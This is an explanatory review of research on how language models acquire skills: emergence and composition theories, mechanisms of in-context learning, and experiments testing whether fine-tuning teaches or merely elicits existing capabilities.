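Suppose the chance of having one ability by time t is 1 − e^(−t). This chance passes 50% at time 0.7, while the chance of having five such abilities passes 50% at time 2.0. The rise for all five also looks steeper on the logarithmic axis that researchers often use. Going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in training time for one ability, but a fourfold increase for all five. On an ordinary axis, the chance of having all five rises slightly more slowly, so part of the steepness comes from the logarithmic axis.

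The same arithmetic makes exact-match scores jump on long answers. But here the multiplication concerns what the model can do rather than how its answer is scored, so giving partial credit for the answer won't necessarily smooth the curve.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) argues that if a model performs reasonably on individual skills, it should do about as well on pairs of skills after a tenfold scale-up, and on groups of four after another. Suppose each scale-up halves the error rate, with the first lowering it from 10% to 5%. Two pieces of text together then contain an error at most 10% of the time, which was the rate for one piece before the scale-up.

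That progress is steady, but *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) proposes a model in which the ability to combine most pairs of skills appears abruptly above a certain amount of compute. Theories of composition therefore differ on whether it produces a real threshold.

They also tend to assume that a model must learn the parts first. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) tested a more flexible version of the quantization model. In its theory, the time to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by the share of examples that need it. A skill that is three times as hard as another but needed five times as often should be learned sooner.

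In one set of artificial tasks, each "child" task required solving a "parent" task and then doing one more calculation. When child tasks were only 1.1 times as common as parent tasks, the networks learned the parent tasks first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the child tasks first, apparently through a direct shortcut. Frequent practice can therefore reverse the expected order of parent before child. This result also answers part of Liu and colleagues' objection that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent.

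In another experiment, each task had one part of its own and one part shared by all the tasks. The loss on one task fell to an intermediate level when the network learned the task's own part, then fell again when it learned the shared part. Loss can therefore show partial progress before the network can perform the whole task. All of this evidence comes from artificial tasks and from a small transformer that learned to write numbers as words, and Minniti and colleagues have not tested their theory on ordinary text.

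### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | What comes first | Effect of a larger model | Differences between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The most used skills | Room for more skills | Few, at a given size and amount of training |
| Saddle-to-saddle | The strongest patterns, or the units with the largest starting weights | Depends on architecture and starting weights | Large in attention models, where starting weights matter most |
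| Singular learning | Simple solutions, then complex ones as data grows | No fixed rule, because complexity isn't a count of parameters | Not its main subject, since it describes an average over solutions |
| Composition | Usually the parts | Longer combinations become possible | Large for composites, because missing one part can ruin the whole |

Models mostly learn simple skills before combinations of them, but this order doesn't show which theory is right, because simple skills also tend to be common, give a strong signal and need few weights. An experiment has to separate these properties, as Minniti and colleagues did by making composite tasks more common than their parts.

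Variation between runs is more informative. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some seeds succeeded and others failed, which counts against a strict version of the quantization model, in which size and training determine exactly which skills a model has. Wang and colleagues saw similar timing across three runs, but they compared a few representative tokens, and narrow skills may vary more. To test whether starting weights cause the variation, researchers could fix the order of the data and change only the starting weights, then do the reverse. If attention layers learn through saddle-to-saddle dynamics, changing the starting weights should matter more than changing the order of the data.

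Shrinking the starting weights would be another good test. In the two-weight example, making the initial product 100 times smaller delays the halfway point from 4.6 to 6.9, and the added delay is twice as long for a pattern half as strong. Nothing in the quantization model would cause a delay. Modern optimizers rescale gradients, so the delay in a language model might differ from this formula, but the saddle theory would be hard to reconcile with no delay at all.

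Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment could test singular learning theory. If the runs that learned the correct rule for forming questions and the runs that learned the simpler rule have equal training losses, the theory predicts that the more common outcome has the lower coefficient. Researchers could estimate the coefficients on one set of runs and use them to predict which rule most new runs will learn.

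Varying the batch size could help distinguish a transition driven by data from one driven by training steps. The free-energy formula depends on the number of examples, while the simplest saddle equations depend on how long gradient descent has run. Doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps before a transition that depends only on data, but leave it unchanged for one that depends only on steps. Aoyama and colleagues' law for induction heads falls between these predictions, since larger batches need fewer steps but more text. Larger batches also make gradients less noisy, which may account for part of the effect, so a decisive test would have to control the noise separately.

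## Explaining how models learn from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains a dozen lines such as "The train was late and filthy -> bar" and "We laughed all evening -> foo", and ends with "I want my money back ->". A good base model will usually answer "bar". Nothing in pretraining made "bar" a label for negative sentences, and the weights don't change while the model reads the prompt. Simple copying doesn't explain the answer either, because the last sentence appears nowhere earlier in the prompt, so an ordinary induction head has nothing to match.

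Nobody designed pretraining to teach this kind of in-context learning, which is also a form of adaptation. An explanation has to show how the model computes an answer from the examples and why learning to predict text produces that computation. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still calls in-context learning poorly understood.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

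A right answer doesn't prove that a model learned a rule from the examples. If they label film reviews "positive" and "negative", the model may recognise sentiment analysis and rely on what it already knows about those words. Changing the labels separates the two abilities:

| Labels in the examples | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning together |
| Chosen at random from the usual labels | Recognition, because the labels carry no information about the rule |
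| Arbitrary symbols | Learning a new link between inputs and labels |
| Swapped | Whether the examples outweigh the meaning of the words |

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared correct labels, random labels and arbitrary symbols on 16 classification datasets. With eight randomly labeled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model still beat guessing by about 10 points, and larger models did little better. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, but large models improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with symbols as with correct labels.

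The flat scores with random labels may hide some improvement. A larger model may be better at recognising the task but also more influenced by the wrong labels, and the two effects would partly cancel.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in the examples but still scored answers by the labels' true meaning. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance. The group concluded that the ability to override word meanings emerges with scale. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same trend in other model families.

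Accuracy can make this change look more abrupt than it is. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, instead measured a margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples support minus that of the other label. They gave Qwen3 base models the same prompts with natural and swapped labels. Half the sum of the two margins measures the effect of the examples, and half the difference measures the effect of word meaning.

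| Parameters | Pull of examples | Pull of word meaning | Margin with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Both pulls grow with model size, but the pull of the examples grows faster. Once it is stronger, the model tends to follow swapped labels, and accuracy can drop below 50% without the model gaining any new ability. The table has only one model per size, but the smallest already had the same types of attention head as the largest.

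Word meaning keeps some influence even in long prompts. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually learned swapped labels significantly less well than normal ones, even with the largest number of examples tested. Recognition and learning also seem to compete during pretraining. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that stronger competition between them goes with worse in-context learning.

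### Inferring the kind of document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and the same inference can identify the task in a prompt. Bayes' rule gives

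P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

and the model's prediction is an average over tasks:

P(answer) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task) × P(task | examples)

Suppose that lines beginning with a name and "was" come from two kinds of document. In 20% of the documents, the next word is the person's nationality with probability 0.6. In the other 80%, which mostly give occupations, that probability is 0.1. Each example such as "Albert Einstein was German" is then six times as likely in the first kind, so it multiplies the odds of the nationality task by six. For the query "Marie Curie was":

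| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 55% |
| 3 | 98% | 59% |

The model uses the examples only to identify which of two previously learned tasks applies, though it seems to learn from them. This also helps explain why random labels reduce performance so little, since the inputs and the format are evidence about the task too.

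However, a prompt is unlike ordinary text. Biographies rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump slightly misleads the model about the task. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still finds the right task if each example provides enough evidence to outweigh the jumps. Longer examples help because they provide more evidence per jump.

They tested the theory on artificial documents generated from five hidden concepts. As predicted, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. The second failure shows the main limit of this version of the account, which explains how a model recognizes a familiar concept but not how it learns an unfamiliar rule.

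### Gradient descent inside the network

A network could learn an unfamiliar rule by running a learning algorithm on the examples as it reads them. Suppose the examples are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network must find the slope w in y = wx. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and repeatedly adds

η × sum of (y − wx) × x

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, w goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The predictions for x = 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the right answer of 6.

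After the first step, the prediction for a query q is η × the sum of y × (x × q). An attention head without the usual softmax (which makes its weights sum to one) can compute exactly this, with each x as a key, q as the query and each y as a value. The next layer can subtract the current prediction for each x from its y and repeat the calculation, so each layer performs one step.

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues worked out this construction and found strong evidence that attention-only transformers learn it when trained on simple regression problems. Deeper transformers learned an accelerated version. Akyürek and colleagues had also shown that a transformer can implement gradient descent for linear regression using simple operations such as multiplication.

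*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that proving suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Even when training produces a good regression method, that method may not be gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error. In the example above, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5, and dividing the first step by 5 instead of multiplying it by 0.1 gives the right slope immediately. Both methods end with the same answer, so to tell them apart, researchers have to compare how quickly the error shrinks from layer to layer.

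All this evidence comes from models trained on regression problems. Pretraining on text might not produce either method.

### Task vectors

Researchers have tested a third account directly in language models. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model compresses the examples S into a single vector θ(S), then answers the query using only that vector:

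answer = f(query, θ(S))

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how researchers extract the vector. They save the model's internal state at the final arrow of a prompt with examples, then insert it at the arrow of a prompt without examples. If the original examples were "hot -> cold" and "tall -> short", the model should complete "fast ->" with "slow". Hendel and colleagues found that this simple structure often held across a range of models and tasks.

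In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the information about the task to a small number of attention heads. The average output of these heads is the function vector that Liu and colleagues later used to compare tasks. Adding it to the model's internal state triggered the task even in ordinary prose unlike the original list of examples. To some extent, the sum of two vectors could trigger a combined task.

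These interventions show that the vector can cause the behaviour, but not how the model computes the vector from the examples. "Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning" conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples. A task vector could also encode the result of Bayesian inference or gradient descent, so finding one doesn't rule out either account.

### Training data that favours in-context learning

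Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked which features of text encourage in-context learning. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or look for a matching character in the sequence. To test in-context learning, they used new characters and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence.

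In-context learning required data that was both bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence, and made up of many rare kinds of character. Models benefit from looking back at earlier examples when characters repeat, and they are slow to memorise characters they rarely see. Increasing the number of kinds from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Giving each kind several possible labels, or more varied handwriting, also encouraged models to use the context.

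Most models did one or the other. Models kept both abilities when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its popularity rank, which is roughly how words are distributed in many languages.

Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, never acquired in-context learning on this data. But in Xie and colleagues' experiments they consistently beat transformers, perhaps because their design resembles the process that generated the training documents. So whether in-context learning needs attention depends on the task.

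### The number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of distinct tasks used in pretraining. Each task was a linear rule with eight coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples of one rule. They compared the trained transformers with two ideal methods.

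The memorising method considers only the rules used in training. It averages them, with weights proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The general method, ridge regression, allows any rule. With one coefficient, its estimate is

w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + σ²)

Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and 3, and a prompt gives the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), which have a slope of 5. With σ² = 0.25, the memorising method gives 3, the training slope nearest to 5. Ridge regression gives 25/5.25, or about 4.8.

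With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new rules. With more tasks, they began to do much better on new rules than memorising would allow. The main threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data per task made the models memorise more below this threshold and generalise more above it.

Memorising would have given a lower training loss on any finite set of tasks. The models solved new tasks only because they fell short of the best possible training loss. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because it doesn't match the best inference from the training tasks. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of training tasks needed for models to solve new ones, while larger models needed more, so size alone doesn't guarantee generality.

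### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. It disappeared even though every training sequence contained the information needed to answer, so the model didn't have to memorise anything.

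Deeper models did not keep the ability longer. Training on more kinds of character made it fade more slowly, and a moderately uneven distribution of those characters delayed both its peak and its decline. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent the fading altogether. Singh and colleagues describe the process as the opposite of grokking, because the model moves from a general solution to a narrower one.

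*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) offers a simple explanation. Rare items tend to make a model use the context, but after enough training even those items have appeared often enough for the model to memorise them.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside two-layer networks that were learning in context. They trained the networks on sequences from K random Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability that each of ten states will follow the current one. A network could predict the next state by identifying which of the K chains it was seeing and recalling that chain's table. It could also count what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which is the only one of the two methods that works on a new chain.

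The two strategies used different circuits. The counting strategy used an induction head, while the recall strategy used early layers to summarise the sequence in a task vector and later layers to turn that vector into a prediction. So the Bayesian and task-vector accounts can both describe the strategy one network uses, while another network with the same architecture uses a different strategy.

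With few chains, the networks went on to memorise them. Above a first threshold, they learned to count, then gradually switched to recall. The time before the switch grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is a second threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ made counting last about four times as long. Above K₂, the networks seemed unable to store the chains reliably, and Gibson and colleagues expect counting to last indefinitely.

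Language models often train on far more text than is optimal for their size, so Singh and colleagues' result is a reason to test in-context learning throughout a long training run. It isn't evidence that the ability will fade, because text, unlike these closed sets of characters and chains, keeps introducing names and terms that a model hasn't memorised.

### Predicting which strategy a model will use

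Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combined these findings in one formula. They assume that a network starts with a preference for simple strategies and gradually moves towards those with lower loss. After N training steps, the log-odds of the memorising strategy over the general one are

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C

Here ΔL is how much memorising lowers the training loss, and C is the penalty for its greater complexity. The group estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs and measuring the resulting file size. The predicted output mixes the two strategies, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising.

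If γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.01 and C = 10, the weight on memorising is 5% after 500,000 steps, 50% after a million and 98% after two million. Doubling the penalty would move the halfway point to four million steps. This is why general behaviour can come first and then fade quite quickly. With more tasks, the penalty grows and the advantage of memorising shrinks, so the general behaviour takes much longer to fade.

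Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants per setting (α, γ and one that controls the complexity penalty), then used them to predict network outputs under conditions left out of the fit. For linear regression, the average R² was 0.97. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before fading would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more, which agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding about model size.

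The formula balances loss against complexity, as the free energy does in singular learning theory, but researchers can estimate its complexity term without access to the weights. Its main weaknesses are that it allows only two strategies and that a program's compressed size may poorly predict how hard the program is for a transformer to learn.

Researchers still disagree about what happens when models are trained on very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw models become more general with further training, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues saw them drift slowly towards memorising. Gibson and colleagues' second threshold comes from a limit on what the network can store, while Wurgaft's formula penalises complexity but has no such limit. Training networks of several sizes on the same large set of tasks would help settle the disagreement.

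Wurgaft and colleagues also show that the dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian is partly about assumptions. The general solution can be the best inference when the prior favors simplicity, but it is not the best inference from the training tasks alone.

### The evidence from large language models

The most detailed evidence about a language model learning arbitrary labels comes from Gao and Gao. They traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters handle prompts like the one with "foo" and "bar":

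1. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers read each example sentence and write its class, such as complaint or compliment, into the internal state at the label that follows.
2. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels towards the output.
4. About two dozen heads push against the most recent label, which corrects a bias towards it.

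Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence in a prompt for Qwen3-4B with a sentence of the opposite class, and the margin fell by 2.87. When they kept the original sentence and copied over only the attention keys at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 from the altered prompt, the margin fell by 2.35. A new sentence of the same class had almost no effect, so the keys carried the sentence's class, not its details.

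The models also have a signal that weakens the lookup when no label has appeared twice. To find out why, Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch. The signal formed only when prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers, which made a repeated label the only sign that the examples would help. This is one of the few cases where researchers have traced part of an in-context mechanism to a specific property of the training data.

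The circuit is a lookup, and Gao and Gao found no step that resembled a gradient update. This is evidence mainly against repeated gradient steps, because a single step from zero is itself a sum of labels weighted by similarity. They also studied sentence classification, not regression. But there is no comparable evidence that a model pretrained on text runs gradient descent on its examples, so the gradient descent explanation is best kept for models trained on regression.

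Bayesian inference describes the broad behaviour of large models well, since prior knowledge and examples both influence the answer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account to practical language models and to activation steering. The account is much harder to test in these models than in a toy model, because nobody can list the tasks in web text or calculate their prior probabilities. It also doesn't identify which parts of the model produce the behaviour.

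Direct interventions in language models support the task vector account, which probably fits familiar tasks best. A model that already knows antonyms needs only a signal to produce one. It has to get an arbitrary pairing, such as "bar" for complaints, from the prompt, and the lookup circuit explains how it retrieves that pairing. Gao and Gao limit their account of the circuit to two classes, up to twelve examples, and models with at most 8 billion parameters. A formula they fitted to the lookup heads' attention on twelve-example prompts failed on prompts with 18 examples, so longer or more complex tasks may work differently.

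Even this kind of learning relies heavily on pretraining. In Gao and Gao's tests, examples could attach a new label to a distinction the model already represented, such as complaint versus compliment. When the distinction was the third letter of a word, or whether something was odd or even, a linear probe could not detect it at the final arrow in the prompt, and adding examples did not help. Writing the missing class into the label positions by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%.

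## Finding out what fine-tuning changes

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on 500 questions about contract law, and its accuracy on new questions rises from 50% to 73%. The training may have taught the model some law. Or the model may have learned the law in pretraining and the examples only taught it to answer with a single letter, in which case fine-tuning elicited the capability. The difference matters for safety as well as for explanation, because someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous skill that a model already has.

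Scores alone can't show whether fine-tuning brought out a capability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden capability can start from the same score as a model without it, and that both can improve with more data. Researchers have therefore restricted what fine-tuning can change, or how much the model can learn from it, to see how much of the improvement remains.

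### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning continues gradient descent on the new examples and can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights. Where the model multiplies an internal state z by a weight matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

new output = Wz + BAz

A shrinks the state to r numbers, and B maps them back to the full width. The rank r is usually small, such as 8. If W has d_in columns and d_out rows, LoRA trains r × (d_in + d_out) numbers instead of d_in × d_out. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

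Even smaller updates can work. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta let a model's weights move only within a small random subspace, so that a few trainable numbers controlled all of them. The intrinsic dimension of a task is how many such numbers a model needs to reach a set share of its fully fine-tuned performance, usually 90%. About 200 were enough for the language model RoBERTa on a test of recognising paraphrases.

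Ben Zaken, Goldberg and Ravfogel later trained only a model's biases, the constants that some layers add to their output, together with a new classification layer. Their method was competitive with full fine-tuning, but the new layer learned the task from scratch, so the result can't show that the base model already had the skill. Panigrahi and colleagues avoided this problem by copying 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's weights into the base model. The resulting model kept over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

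*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

A small update is some evidence of elicitation, but not proof. Ten thousand parameters can store a fair number of new facts, so we also need to examine what the update does.

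### One push for every input

If fine-tuning only has to select a skill the model already has, it could make the same change whatever the question. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this by splitting the LoRA update into two parts. Writing ΔW for BA and μ for the average internal state over many inputs,

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The term ΔWμ is the same for every input, and the rest varies. For example, suppose each state is a single number, ΔW multiplies it by 0.5, and three inputs have states of 9, 10 and 11. LoRA then adds 4.5, 5 and 5.5, which is a shared term of 5 plus varying terms of −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

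They trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, 14 of them already instruction-tuned. The 26 benchmarks included 17 tasks with labelled answers, in subjects such as science, law and medicine. The other nine were behaviours: four styles, such as writing in French or like a pirate, three transformations, such as returning the last word of the input, and two arbitrary maps. One map was a letter cipher and the other a lookup table. After training, Gröger and colleagues ran each model with only one part of its update:

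| Benchmarks | Gain kept with only the shared part | Gain kept without the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Styles | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher and lookup table | 74% | 26% |

Keeping 85% of the gain means that if LoRA raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the shared part alone raises it to 77%.

The group then trained a shared push directly. Their "shift adapter" learns one vector per layer and adds it to the internal state at every position, for every input. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it has 43,008 trainable numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. The average accuracies on the 17 tasks were:

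| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.620 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 0.745 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 |

The shift adapter adds the same vector for every question, so the frozen base model must compute any difference between the answers to two questions. The two small methods also mostly solved the same questions. Of the questions that one newly answered correctly, the other answered 82% correctly, compared with 51% expected by chance. A vector trained on one task had almost no effect, on average, on the other 16 tasks, so it didn't improve the model generally.

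This is strong evidence that fine-tuning mostly elicited existing abilities on these tasks, but weaker evidence that LoRA itself works by a shared push. The 85% and 61% add up to more than 100% because either part of the update can produce most of the task gain on its own. These percentages also depend on how researchers estimate μ. Gröger and colleagues normally averaged the states at the last token of the input. When they averaged over the whole prompt, the shared part alone kept 70% of the gain, and the update without it kept 93%.

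The trained LoRA moved the internal states for different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the shared direction on the 17 tasks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a LoRA with random weights scored 0.84. Internal states probably have so much in common that almost any fixed matrix pushes them in similar directions. The better evidence is that the trained LoRA's shared direction resembled the separately trained shift vector (0.64), whereas the random LoRA's didn't (0.06).

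The choice of tasks also matters, because all 17 involve choosing from a fixed set of answers. The largest gain was on sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, where accuracy rose from 51% to 98%, and learning which labels to use may account for much of that gain. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the shift adapter raised accuracy only from 21% to 28%. Full fine-tuning may have scored lower because it was limited to 500 training steps, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do with far more data.

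### Tables and rules the model doesn't know

A constant vector can also store new information. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on lookup tables with random entries, which no model could have learned in pretraining. An adapter could hold about 200 entries. On a table of 500 entries, it answered only 115 correctly, while even a rank-1 LoRA got 95% right. So the fact that a constant vector performs as well as LoRA on a task is not enough to show elicitation.

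Testing on items left out of training is more informative. A shift adapter trained on 8 of a table's 26 letters correctly answered 28% of prompts that used those letters and 0.1% of prompts that used the others, so it had only stored the table entries it was trained on. LoRA scored 48% and 0%. The shift adapter did generalise styles. With eight training examples, it achieved 59% of the gain it got from 80, on instructions it had never seen.

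The lookup skill itself seems to come from the base model. The researchers averaged 24 shift vectors trained on different tables. With this average vector and no table, models nearly always invented an entry, but they returned real entries when the researchers added a second vector that held a table's contents. Fine-tuning can therefore elicit a procedure and teach the facts it uses at the same time.

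Researchers may even be able to predict which rules a shift can elicit. Gröger and colleagues wrote six rules for labelling lists of made-up words, and fitted linear probes for the labels in four unadapted models. Chance accuracy was 33%.

- For rules based on the first letter or the number of words, the probes scored 77% to 100%, and the shift adapters 70% to 100%.
- For rules based on the number of letters or vowels, and for random labels, both stayed near chance.

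No shift adapter learned a rule that the probe couldn't find. But on the vowel rule, a rank-64 LoRA reached 55% in one model and 52% in another, compared with 37% and 36% for the shift adapter, so LoRA had added something that a constant shift couldn't. The learnable rules weren't necessarily easy to elicit, since the adapters trained on 10,000 lists per rule.

Gröger and colleagues also repeated the comparison at 15 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. After 9 billion tokens of training, a shift adapter could already raise accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science, law and medical questions, the adapted model generally did no better than always giving the most common answer until after 105 billion tokens.

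In another test, the model was trained to answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA produced 40 to 42 of the scripts, a shift adapter produced only 7 or 8, and LoRA's shared part alone produced none. At 105 billion tokens, all three produced nearly all of them.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the capacity formed between those two checkpoints. But each LoRA had trained on only 160 examples, which seems too few to teach a language, so the earlier model may already have had the skill in a form that a constant push couldn't bring out. The test also checked only which script appeared, so a model could pass by writing nonsense in Thai script.

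### Random guesses near the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and removed gradient descent from adaptation altogether. They added random noise to all of a pretrained model's weights and checked whether its score improved. They define solution density as

δ(m) = the probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m

Here θ is the pretrained weights, ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, and m is the required improvement. If 5 of 1,000 noisy copies improve by at least five points, the density for that improvement is about 0.5%.

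The chance that at least one of N guesses succeeds is 1 − (1 − δ)^N:

| Solution density | Chance of success in 100 guesses | Chance of success in 5,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Guessing is impractical around an untrained network because solutions there are very rare. Gan and Isola found that solutions were more common around larger pretrained models. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, none of the noisy copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters matched or beat the original, compared with 64% of the copies of a model with 32 billion. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

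Those percentages include copies that only matched the original's score. Even if the noise had no effect, chance variation in the answers would put about half the copies at or above that score. Much of the rise could therefore be due to larger models tolerating noise better. The share of copies that gained at least five points also rose with model size, which is better evidence of useful solutions nearby.

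Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise.
2. Score every copy on the same 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. On a new question, let the 50 copies vote, and return the most common answer.

The final test has to use new questions, because when scores are based on 200 examples, the top scorer among 5,000 equally good copies could appear as much as 10 points better than average by chance.

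On GSM8K, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 79.8% to 87.1%, with 50 votes per question. Two reinforcement-learning methods reached about 83%, but they gave only one answer per question. Voting alone, without changing the weights, raised the original model's score to 82.5%, so part of RandOpt's advantage came from voting. An evolutionary search that also used voting reached 87.9%, so RandOpt's random guessing worked about as well as a more careful search.

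A large share of the gain came from formatting. The scoring program accepted an answer only after a special marker. In Gan and Isola's breakdown of one GSM8K run, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong. Fixing the format accounted for about three fifths of the newly correct answers, and some of the rest probably came from voting. Gan and Isola found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from formatting.

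Their noisy copies were usually specialists, better at some tasks and worse at others. In a small experiment with a network that predicts curves, such specialists appeared only after pretraining on several kinds of curve. Without pretraining, adding noise produced nothing useful. A model pretrained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect on them, and its noisy copies varied little. Gan and Isola say it is still unclear whether varied training data explains the effect in language models.

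Gröger and colleagues repeated the search with 300 noisy copies at each noise level and a stricter standard, counting a copy as successful only if it gained at least ten points on new questions. On GSM8K, they found successful copies in 12 of the 18 models. On the nine behaviours, they found them in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and never for French, the pirate style or the grumpy-critic style. These three behaviours also survived the least change to a trained shift vector. Most of these models can write French when asked, so a failed random search is poor evidence that a model lacks a skill.

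### How much information fine-tuning adds

Counting parameters or guesses is an indirect way of measuring how much a model had to learn. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring it in bits. Their excess description length is

(total loss on the training examples, each measured just before the model trains on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per answer, which is what guessing would give, and both finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first gets there after five examples, so its total is about 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its total is about 450 bits. The starting and final scores are identical, but the first result looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

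The amounts differ because selecting an existing skill takes little information. Picking one of 1,000 skills takes about 10 bits. A random table of 500 entries, each with 64 possible answers, contains 3,000 bits and can't be described in fewer.

The measure is near zero for random labels, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples. Learning the answer format shows up as a brief burst at the start of training. But the result depends on the training method as well as the model. If the learning rate is too low, a model may need hundreds of examples to express something it already knows, and fine-tuning would then appear to have taught it.

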